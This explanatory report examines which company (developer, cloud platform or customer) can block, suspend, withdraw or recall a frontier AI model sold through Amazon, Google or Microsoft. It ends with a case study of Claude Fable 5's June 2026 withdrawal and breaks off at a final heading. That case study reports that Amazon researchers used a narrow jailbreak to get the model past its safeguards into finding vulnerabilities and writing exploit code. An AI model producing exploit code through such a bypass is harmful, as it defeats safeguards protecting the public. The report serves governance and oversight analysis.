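# Who can stop an AI model served through a cloud platform or reseller

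## What does it mean to stop a model that is sold through a cloud?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. A business that wants to build something on such a model can buy access from the company that trained it. It can also go through a cloud company, which rents out computers, storage and software in its own data centres and offers models from several makers alongside them. Amazon does this through its Bedrock service, Microsoft through Foundry on its Azure cloud, and Google through what many buyers still know as Vertex AI. (The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the current name as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.)

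Buying a model through a cloud is convenient because it comes on the same bill and under the same security controls as everything else the business runs there. But it also puts another company between the model's maker and its users. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, or a government orders it off the market, it is no longer obvious who can switch it off.

In this report, the developer is the company that trained the model. The platform is the cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) through which the model reaches buyers. The customer is the organisation that buys access and builds something on the model, and an end user is a person who uses what the customer built. Direct service means that the customer buys from the developer without a platform between them. A reseller sells access to a model it did not make, either by itself or as part of the reseller's own product. Some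 resellers are aggregators, which offer many models through one interface and send each request to one of several hosts. One company can hold two of these roles. For example, Google is both developer and platform when it sells Gemini from its own cloud.

### The path of one request

Suppose a travel insurer has built a claims assistant on Claude, which it buys through Amazon Bedrock. A policyholder whose ferry was cancelled asks in the insurer's app whether her policy covers a night in a hotel. She is the end user. She has no account with Amazon or Anthropic, and the app may not show that either company is involved.

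Her question goes first to the insurer's server. Software there builds a prompt, the full text the model will receive, from her question, the wording of her policy, and the insurer's standing instructions on what the assistant must not promise. The software also specifies which of Bedrock's many models to use and sends everything to Amazon through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another.

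The insurer has an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and its software has to prove that each request comes from that account. The account holds the insurer's bills and its rules on who may do what. The software can use an access key, a pair of codes of which one identifies the caller and the other stays secret. Or it can take on a role, a set of permissions that the insurer has defined and can lend to a program. According to AWS's *Making inference requests*, the customer has to allow its role to call the model before it can send a request, and the customer can later withdraw that permission. Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the UK's environment department, lists an AWS logging tool that records each call with the user's identity, the time and the network address.

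The request then reaches a machine that holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the model. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. On Bedrock, the copy is in an account that Amazon operates and the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. AWS's *How inference works in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the model predicts a probable sequence of tokens (small units of text) to follow the prompt, and Bedrock returns that sequence as the output. The insurer probably shares the machine with others, because customers who pay by usage share the model's computing environment, according to Packt's *Network flow*, part of a technical handbook on Bedrock. The answer goes back to the insurer's server, which may check it or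 attach a claim form before sending it to the policyholder's phone.

Anthropic made the model but has no part in this route, though it would if the insurer had bought access differently. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS (2026) offered it to customers through Bedrock, which Amazon runs, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs while AWS handles billing and login. The two would look the same to the policyholder, and the insurer would get an AWS bill either way. But which company runs the service matters a great deal when someone wants to stop the model.

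The route to a model can also include an intermediary. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, a program that sits between a customer's applications and the models they use. In one set-up that TrueFoundry documents, the gateway takes on the customer's role and uses it to call the model on Bedrock. An aggregator sits in a similar position and often has its own account with the host.

### How much passes through the platforms

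Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That article drew on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on October 26, 2026. Total revenue for the half-year was $16.29 billion, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, so these sales came to roughly $7.8 billion. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays Reuters, reports shares of 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, though the 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google.

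These figures cover one developer and measure revenue, which need not track the number of requests. They also group revenue by who bills the customer. Hindustan Times says the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, a description that would fit both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. The 48% may therefore include some business that Anthropic serves itself, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share of revenue for which a platform runs the model.

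There is more than one defensible answer to who sells a model offered through a cloud. Anthropic counts the full price of a cloud sale as its own revenue and treats the platform's cut (about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025) as a marketing cost, on the grounds that Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, according to 龙's article, but the accounting dispute does not settle who can stop the model.

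ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives in 2026 and found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow. The exact figure deserves little weight because the poll measured opinions and Zapier sells software, but the result does suggest that many executives see a stop as a serious event for their own business.

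### Four sizes of stop

"Switching off the model" can mean four rather different acts. The examples are invented.

- A block refuses a single request. The policyholder asks the assistant to forge a doctor's note and gets a refusal, and her next question goes through as usual.
- A suspension cuts off one customer. Thieves run a fraud scheme with the insurer's stolen access key, so the platform shuts out the insurer's account and nobody else's.
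- A withdrawal removes a model from one platform for all its customers. Amazon takes the model off Bedrock, while a rival insurer that buys the same model from Microsoft notices nothing.
- A recall removes a model from every service that offers it. The developer finds that the model gives usable help with a nerve agent, and by evening no one can buy access anywhere, direct service included.

Blocking, suspension, withdrawal and recall each act on a different part of the path between the customer and the model. Blocking a request requires inspecting the request or the answer, and the tools for that can be separate from the model. AWS described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. A suspension applies to an account or its permissions, so a machine shared by several customers can keep serving the others.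 A withdrawal takes the platform's copy out of service. A recall has to reach every copy, so it stays incomplete if someone who holds a copy will not cooperate.

A careful company cannot always choose the narrowest stop that would do the job, because it may not know which users to cut off. Claude Fable 5 went offline for everyone in June 2026 after an order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software firm Avantra, told ITPro that switching the models off for all users was the only way to comply in time.

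Retirement, the planned end of a model version after advance notice, is a separate matter. (A customer who missed the notice will see much the same error message.)

### Stopping a model and stopping an agent

Each of the four stops ends access to a model or to one of its answers. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts through tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, run a command or send a payment. According to the research firm Sacra, customers who buy Claude directly or through a cloud can define the tools the model may call and build agents around their own data and business systems.

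The insurer's payout agent might work as follows. Its software sends the model a list of tools and a task, which is to settle the approved ferry claims. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to put into it, such as a payment of €140 to a given account. The software makes the payment, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as complete. The model only produces text, and a program running on computers the insurer chooses turns that text into payments.

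Now suppose the platform suspends the insurer when the agent has settled 1,700 of 4,000 claims. The next call fails, so the model can't send any more instructions. But any payments the software has already sent to the bank will probably go through, and the program is still running with its bank login. Depending on how the insurer's engineers wrote it, the program may shut down, retry every minute all night, or use a fallback, which automatically switches to another model or host. With a fallback, the payments resume after a pause that nobody notices. If the program shuts down, 2,300 people are left without their money, and there may be no clear record of who they are.

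The insurer could instead stop the program or cancel its login for the bank. Either would end the payments, even though the insurer could still access the model. So the power to halt an agent lies mostly with whoever runs the program and controls its tools, while the parties along the request path can end model access. The distinction hardly matters for a small firm that sends a chatbot a few questions a day. It matters more as agents run longer. AWS advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention, and if access ends during such a run, more actions may be under way and fewer people may be watching.

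### Can it, may it, must it?

A question like "can Anthropic stop this?" combines several questions, because a company may be able to shut off a model without having the right to, or the reverse. It helps to apply three tests to each party separately.

A party has the technical means to stop a model if it controls something that access depends on, such as a key, a permission, an account or the running copy of the weights. To stop a particular customer, it also needs to know which customer to cut off. According to AWS, model developers on Bedrock cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and answers, so a developer that wanted to suspend one abusive customer might not be able to identify that customer unless the platform or someone else told it.

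Under the contract test, a party can stop a model if it has the contractual right to do so. A model sold through a cloud usually reaches the end user through a chain of contracts: developer with platform, platform with customer, and customer with end user. Each contract binds the parties that sign it, so a right in one does not automatically carry over to the next. A customer can also have an agreement with the developer, even where the platform collects the money. If a company cuts off access without contractual grounds, the access is still gone, but the company may owe damages.

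The legal test is whether a statute, a regulator's order or a court order requires the party to stop the model. But that duty may fall on a party that cannot shut the model off.

The ability, the right and the duty to stop a model can belong to different parties. Suppose a regulator orders a developer, and only the developer, to end all access to a flawed model by midnight. The travel insurer uses the model through a platform that runs its own copy. The developer can shut down its direct service in minutes, but it cannot cut off the insurer, because the platform issued the keys and runs the machines. The developer's contract lets it demand that the platform withdraw the model, but gives the platform ten days to do so. The platform could end the insurer's access almost at once, but the order does not cover it, and its contract with the insurer allows an immediate cut-off only for unpaid bills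 or abuse, neither of which has occurred. The insurer can stop using the model whenever it likes, but it has no duty to do so and may be the last to hear about the flaw. Unless the insurer stops by itself, or the platform acts early and risks a claim from its customers, the insurer's policyholders will still be getting answers from the model after midnight.

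## Who runs the servers when a model is bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft?

Whether Anthropic could take a Claude model away from the travel insurer on its own depends on which version of the service the insurer bought, and the versions are easy to confuse. Amazon and Google each sell Claude in two versions, one that the cloud company runs and one that Anthropic runs. Microsoft also sells two versions, but Anthropic runs both. The cloud company bills the customer in every case.

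In each arrangement, the power to withdraw a model depends largely on who holds the copy of the weights used to answer requests, who runs inference on it, and who can access the machines. The developer always keeps a master copy, but that copy is not used to answer cloud customers' requests. Most of the evidence is the companies' own product documentation. Outsiders have few ways to check it, but customers and their auditors rely on it, and it is probably right about something as basic as who operates a service.

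### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon describes its arrangement more fully than Google or Microsoft. After a developer delivers a finished model to AWS, Bedrock makes what AWS calls a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software and puts it in a Model Deployment Account. This is an account on Amazon's cloud, much like the insurer's, except that the Bedrock service team owns and operates it. There is one for each developer in each AWS Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm). Developers have no access to these accounts, according to AWS's data-protection guide as of June 3, 2026.

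In programming, a deep copy duplicates everything, while a shallow copy can contain pointers back to the original and breaks if someone deletes the original. If Amazon uses "deep copy" in this sense, Anthropic could erase every file on its own servers and Bedrock would still answer the insurer's policyholders. AWS mentions software but not the weights. The copy must include the weights, though, because Bedrock could not answer anything without them.

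A developer could in principle keep control over a copy of its model that it had handed over, as some software makers do by having their programs contact a licence server at each start and stop working if the server refuses. AWS does not describe such a check for Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, calls to a model stay inside the AWS network, so a check with the developer on each request seems unlikely.

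Anthropic's account of Bedrock agrees with Amazon's. A comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, as it stood on November 13, 2026, lists AWS as the operator of Bedrock's whole stack, the manager of its rate limits and the data processor, a privacy-law term for a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. Bedrock customers do not need an account with Anthropic.

Amazon is therefore the company that withdraws a model from Bedrock. Anthropic can ask Amazon to do so, and may be able to insist under its contract, but neither company's documentation describes a way for Anthropic to do it alone.

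Amazon could stop the model by shutting down its copies, which would mean acting in every Region that has one. AWS opened Claude Fable 5 in Northern Virginia and Stockholm on the first day, so under the one-account-per-Region rule there were probably at least two copies from the start. Amazon could instead leave the copies running and refuse requests. It evidently has the controls for that, because it gave customers access to Fable 5 gradually, enabling accounts partly on the basis of their Bedrock usage. It could presumably use the same controls to disable individual accounts.

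Customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic before Bedrock would let them use Fable 5, so the statement that developers see no customer traffic is no longer true of every model. This may help Anthropic find out which customer to worry about. But going by AWS's description, Anthropic still can't get into the Model Deployment Account, so it would need Amazon to act on whatever it found.

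### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on Amazon Bedrock a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). They run on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that loads a model and generates its answers, according to AWS's blog post on the launch.

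AWS states the rule about deployment accounts for model providers in general, with no exception for OpenAI. So OpenAI is probably in the same position as Anthropic, with a copy of its model running in an account it cannot enter. The evidence is a bit thinner than for Claude, because it consists of a general rule plus the fact that the models run on Amazon's engine. (For Claude on Bedrock, the developer's own documentation says who operates the service.)

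The launch included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which programmers can use as an app, from the command line or inside a code editor. The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* reports that all requests go through Bedrock. Amazon could therefore cut off Codex's access to its model on this route. As with the insurer's payout agent, that would not stop a command already running on the programmer's laptop.

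### Claude Platform on AWS

Claude Platform on AWS, launched on May 11, 2026, is the second way to buy Claude through Amazon. It looks similar to Bedrock on an invoice, but Anthropic operates it, according to both AWS (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic's text lists two differences between the service and Bedrock, which are who operates it and which features the customer gets.

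When Claude Platform on AWS launched, Anthropic processed customer data outside AWS's security boundary. By November 2026, it was using AWS infrastructure to receive requests, run inference and store customers' content. Anthropic may still do this work elsewhere for workspaces (the containers for one project's usage and files) created before September 18, 2026. So a request from the insurer could now go to an Amazon data centre through either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon's staff would operate the model on Bedrock, while Anthropic's staff would operate it on Claude Platform on AWS, using infrastructure that Amazon provides.

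The location of the machines is therefore a poor guide to who can withdraw a model, and the path of a request is more useful. The insurer's software signs the request with its AWS credentials and sends it to a gateway. The gateway checks the insurer's permissions and obtains a token, a small signed file that identifies the caller, from AWS's security service. It forwards the token to Anthropic, whose service runs the model and returns the answer.

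Either AWS or Anthropic can stop requests from being answered. A request that the gateway refuses never reaches the model. AWS could presumably close the gateway to everybody, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether AWS could block one Claude model and let the others through. Anthropic can stop serving a model without Amazon's cooperation.

Anthropic routinely refuses requests on this route. It manages the rate limits directly, outside AWS's quota system, and each customer has a monthly spending cap that depends on its usage tier. When a customer hits the cap, its requests fail until the first of the next month or until Anthropic moves it to a higher tier. The cap exists for billing, and it is not very exact because spending figures can lag by about two hours. But it shows that Anthropic has the technical ability to refuse all of one customer's requests for other reasons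 too.

The service also complicates the earlier point that the power to halt an agent lies mostly with whoever runs the program. Customers can use Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic's service, rather than the customer's server, keeps the agent's session going. If the insurer had built its payout agent this way, Anthropic could stop the agent as well as the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, a session can run for up to six hours without user input before the customer has to authenticate again. (The same product bought directly from Anthropic has no such limit.) An agent that started at eleven at night might therefore run until five in the morning even if the insurer cancelled its AWS credentials at midnight, unless somebody ended the session itself. The six-hour rule alone does not rule this out, so an insurer building a payout agent would do well to test it.

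Claude Platform on AWS uses separate computing capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service, and Anthropic says customers can run work on more than one of them and use one as a fallback for another. If Amazon took Fable 5 off Bedrock and did nothing else, a customer who had also set up Claude Platform on AWS could switch to the same model there within seconds, on the same AWS bill. To cut off that customer's access through AWS, Amazon would have to close the gateway too, or Anthropic would have to stop serving the model.

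### Google Cloud

Google offers Gemini on its Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) alongside "partner models", which other companies developed and Google provides as a managed service. Customers send requests to Google's endpoints (the network addresses where a service accepts requests) and do not have to set up any machines. As of November 30, 2026, Google Cloud listed partner models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral and AI21 Labs.

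Google's guide to these models does not say who holds the weights or whether the developer can get into the machines, whereas Amazon states flatly that developers have no access. Google does promise not to share customers' prompts and the models' answers with third parties, but that promise is about data. A developer could conceivably update or shut down a model without being able to read what customers send to it.

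Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, as it stood on November 10, 2026, states that Google operates the service, manages the quotas and governs how customers' data is handled. Google must therefore control a working copy of the weights, though neither company says so explicitly.

Google also sets the retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own schedule. A retirement decision at Anthropic therefore does not switch off the model at Google, which may keep serving a version of Claude after Anthropic has stopped offering it directly, or drop one earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic's list for the Google-run service still included Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, marked as deprecated, while its lists for the services it runs itself on AWS and Azure included none of them. This may be an example of the schedules differing, but it is only suggestive, because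 Claude Platform on AWS was six months old and may never have carried the older models.

Customers of Google's service cannot pick a single region for Claude models newer than Sonnet 4.6. They have to use either a global endpoint, which sends each request to any region with spare capacity, or a multi-region endpoint that covers the United States or the European Union. If somebody took down a recent model in one region, the endpoint would probably send requests to another, and customers might notice only slower answers. Google can avoid this problem by refusing requests for the model at the endpoint, which it controls, but a developer with access to only some of the machines could not.

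Anthropic once had a say in who could use its models on Google's cloud. According to a reply in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google passed access requests to Anthropic for approval. The thread is about a much older generation of Claude and may not describe any current model. Approving new users also doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic could stop existing ones.

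Since October 2026 there has been a second way to buy Claude from Google. In *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced a version that Anthropic manages, alongside the one that Google manages. Inference for the new version also runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Google handles the customer's login and billing, according to Google Cloud's comparison of the two versions. As with Claude Platform on AWS, which divides the work in a similar way, Anthropic can withdraw a model by itself, and Google can probably block access at the login.

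A manager at the insurer could not use the supplier's name on the invoice to tell which version the company had bought, since it is Google in both cases, but the engineers could tell from the code. Programs connect to the Google-managed service through a software component called AnthropicVertex, and to the Anthropic-managed one through AnthropicGoogleCloud. On Amazon, the corresponding components are AnthropicBedrock (or AnthropicBedrockMantle) and AnthropicAWS.

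Google announced OpenAI's models on Google Cloud on October 21, 2026, at first for a limited number of business customers. StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026), a Romanian report, says the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. Given the example of Claude, this settles very little about who runs the servers. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that programmers can connect Codex to Google's platform and that Google Cloud then processes the model requests. So Google probably runs inference, but it is unclear what access OpenAI has kept. At the end of November, Google still labelled every OpenAI model on its list a preview, so the arrangement could change.

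### Azure and Foundry

Microsoft's Foundry catalogue puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side, but Microsoft has very different roles in the two cases.

Microsoft runs inference for the OpenAI models on Azure, and customers' data stays within Azure's boundary, according to InfoQ (2026). This evidence is second-hand, because InfoQ is a trade news site and mentions the arrangement only as a contrast in an article about Claude's release in Foundry and the difficulties it poses for European customers. The article also cites a LinkedIn commenter, Gregor Beuster, who says it is much easier to get approval for OpenAI's models because they are native to Azure. If Microsoft runs inference, it must have a working copy of the weights, which it holds under a licence from OpenAI, and it can take that copy out of service. InfoQ does not discuss whether OpenAI's staff can also access the machines.

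Anthropic sells Claude through the marketplace in Foundry, and the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill. Anthropic also runs the model, though the marketplace sale alone doesn't establish that. Google sells OpenAI's models through its own marketplace, and there Google appears to process the requests.

Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, acts as the data processor and provides the service-level agreement (SLA), which promises the customer a certain standard of availability. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also names Anthropic as the operator.

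Customers who set up a Claude model in Foundry choose whether to host it on Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's. With the Azure option, Azure infrastructure receives the requests and runs inference on its graphics processors (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of November 26, 2026, describes both options as services that Anthropic operates. Here too, when the model is hosted on Azure, the cloud company supplies the hardware and the developer runs the model.

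Microsoft Foundry's Azure-hosted option covers some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's own servers. For Claude Fable 5, the technical position on Foundry in late 2026 is therefore nearly the opposite of the one on Bedrock. If Anthropic stops serving the model, Foundry customers lose it at once, without Microsoft having to do anything. Foundry also follows Anthropic's schedule for retiring models, whereas Google sets its own.

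Microsoft still controls customers' access. The endpoint, keys and permissions all belong to the customer's Azure account. Each response includes two ID numbers for support requests, one of them from Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway software. This suggests that traffic passes through a Microsoft gateway on its way to Anthropic, whichever hosting option the customer chose. Microsoft could probably refuse requests there or remove Claude from the catalogue. As far as the documentation shows, it could not run the model itself if Anthropic wanted to stop.

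If a developer wanted to withdraw a model from Bedrock and Amazon disagreed, Amazon would be physically able to keep it running, whatever its contract allowed. Microsoft could not do this with Claude on Foundry, but it probably could with OpenAI's models.

### Models with published weights

The developers of the models discussed so far keep the weights private, sharing them with a few companies at most. An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes for anyone to download. One example on Google's list of partner models is Mistral Small 3.1, from the French company Mistral.

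If the insurer replaced Claude with an open-weight model on Bedrock, Amazon would hold a copy and run inference. AWS's rule about deployment accounts would keep the developer out, as it does for Anthropic. In these respects, the arrangement would differ little technically from Claude on Bedrock, and only Amazon could withdraw the model.

A platform that wants an open-weight model can download the files like anybody else. Amazon, by contrast, gets Claude because Anthropic delivers it, and a developer that delivers its model this way can at least decline to deliver the next version if it is unhappy with the platform. The developer of an open-weight model may have no agreement with the platform and no staff who deal with it, and might learn only from the news that the platform offers its model. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but the hosts decide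 whether to replace the old one. Some developers work with the platform as partners, as Mistral does with Google, and may then have more influence. Google does not say whether such a partner gets any access to the running service.

A withdrawal by the platform also achieves less. If Amazon took the open-weight model off Bedrock, the insurer could download the weights, rent computers from Amazon or another company, and run the model itself. The platform would then have no model service to withdraw. The cloud company could still cut off the rented machines, but that would suspend only one customer. If the insurer ran the model on its own hardware, no outside company in the chain could stop it by technical means. Nobody can recall an open-weight model either, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

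Few buyers will run a large model themselves, since that takes expensive hardware and people who understand it. Most customers of an open-weight model on a cloud platform probably depend on the platform about as much as Claude's customers on Bedrock do. The main difference is that the developer of an open-weight model has no technical control over it and may have no contract to rely on either.

### Who operates what

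The table covers the technical position as of late 2026, not contracts. "Probably" marks an inference from who runs the service, and "unstated" marks a point not covered in the documents and reports above.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights in use | Who runs inference | Who can get into the machines | Who can carry out a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon; Anthropic cannot | Amazon |
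| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, under AWS's general rule | Amazon | Amazon; OpenAI cannot, under the general rule | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, probably | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon's access unstated | Anthropic; Amazon could probably close the gateway, but whether for a single model is unstated |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google, probably | Google | Google, probably; Anthropic's access unstated | Google; whether Anthropic can is unstated |
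| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, probably | Anthropic | Anthropic, probably; Google's access unstated | Anthropic; Google could probably block access at login |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (preview) | Unstated | Google, probably | Unstated | Google, probably; whether OpenAI can is unstated |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, probably | Microsoft, according to InfoQ | Microsoft, probably; OpenAI's access unstated | Microsoft; whether OpenAI can is unstated |
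| Claude in Foundry, on Azure infrastructure | Anthropic, probably | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft's access unstated | Anthropic; Microsoft could probably refuse requests at its gateway |
| Claude in Foundry, on Anthropic infrastructure (includes Fable and Mythos) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft's access unstated | Anthropic; Microsoft could probably refuse requests at its gateway |
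| Open-weight model on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, and anyone else who has downloaded them | Amazon | Amazon; the developer cannot, under the general rule | Amazon, but only for Bedrock |
| Open-weight model that the customer runs on rented machines | The customer, and anyone else who has downloaded them | The customer | The customer; the cloud company's access unstated | Nobody; the cloud company can only cut off that customer's machines |

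## How was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn from the clouds in June 2026?

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and switched it off for everyone three days later. On the same day as Fable 5, it released Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both of Amazon's services offered Fable 5 from the first day, and Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft Foundry must have carried it too, because Anthropic later listed Foundry among the services where it had to restore access.

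Anthropic needed Amazon's help to stop the model on Bedrock. It probably also needed Google's help on Google Cloud, where Google ran the only version of Claude then available. The June withdrawal therefore tested whether a developer can get a model off another company's machines, and how long that takes.

### Amazon's warning

The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which was selling the model. Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials in the Trump administration on Thursday, June 11. It is unclear whether Amazon tested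 the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

Amazon ran the Bedrock copy of Fable 5, so it could probably have refused requests for the model that same Thursday. There is no sign that it did. It took its doubts to the government instead, and seems to have left the model on sale until Anthropic, which had wanted to keep selling it, asked for its removal the next evening. Amazon may have thought that the flaw did not justify taking a product away from its customers, doubted that its contract allowed this, or needed more than a day to decide.

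Anthropic replied that the bypass was a narrow jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable 5 found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

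By June 30 Anthropic had run more tests, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product in its own defence, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check the comparison, so inventing it would have been risky. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

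The government may have had a different worry. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability. On that view, what this bypass produced matters less than the fact that Amazon got through one of the barriers between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities, since the next person might get further. Anthropic replied that it had expected small leaks and had built its safeguards in layers so that one leak would not open up the rest. Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not say on what evidence. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. The published evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from the company itself.

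### The order of June 12

After Jassy's warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since the callers may have discussed the bypass without calling it a national security threat. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If so, the government issued an order after failing to get a voluntary withdrawal.

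Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an export control directive from the Commerce Department, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. This directive told Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

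By Anthropic's account, the directive did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

A narrower stop would have been especially difficult on a platform. On Bedrock, Amazon's account records identify the travel insurer but not the people typing the questions. The insurer may have some policyholders' passport details, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon can look them up. Closing the model in Stockholm and leaving it running in Northern Virginia might have cut off customers abroad, but it would not have met the terms of the directive, because a Canadian living in Ohio is a foreign national, and so is a programmer on a work visa at an American bank. National Law Review's article adds that a company's duties could extend to foreign staff who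 reach the model through internal tools or agents that call it automatically.

The order concerned only some of Fable 5's users, but it led to a recall that affected people far beyond the United States. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model before it was withdrawn, and French politicians took the episode as proof that a country relying on foreign AI can lose it overnight.

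### Friday evening

Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern on June 12, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm (01:26 UTC on June 13), Amazon wrote in its own notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, and that customers could keep using every other model. Two outage-tracking websites kept copies with the same text and time: Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS also confirmed the request to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

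Amazon had therefore received Anthropic's request and told its customers about it within about four hours of the directive. It is less certain when Fable 5 stopped responding on Bedrock, because Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, not that access had ended. The 36-minute gap doesn't show how quickly Amazon acted, because Anthropic may have made its request long before it posted anything.

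The 90-minute deadline doesn't establish when access ended either. Counted from 5:21 pm, it would have expired at 6:51 pm, about two hours before Anthropic's notice. Perhaps access ended well before the companies announced it, or the deadline ran from an earlier phone call, or Anthropic missed it. A Bedrock customer that was using Fable 5 that evening could probably narrow down the time, because its AWS log would show the last successful request.

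Even with that uncertainty, the case shows that a developer can get its model removed from a platform's machines within hours on a Friday evening, just by asking. The circumstances were very favourable, though. Amazon's own researchers had found the flaw and its chief executive had taken it to the government, so Amazon was less likely than almost any other company to refuse. Refusing would also have left foreign users with access to a model that the Commerce Department had just barred them from using. Fable 5 was also only three days old, and AWS was still opening it to accounts gradually, so few Bedrock customers can have depended on it.

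A platform might well be slower to remove a model that thousands of companies had built on for a year, particularly if the developer cited only its own concerns and not a government order. The June case provides no evidence of what happens when a platform refuses a developer's request to remove a model. It provides very little evidence of what a platform does when the developer hasn't asked, since the only example is the day between Jassy's warning and the directive, when Amazon apparently left the model running.

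### Google and Microsoft

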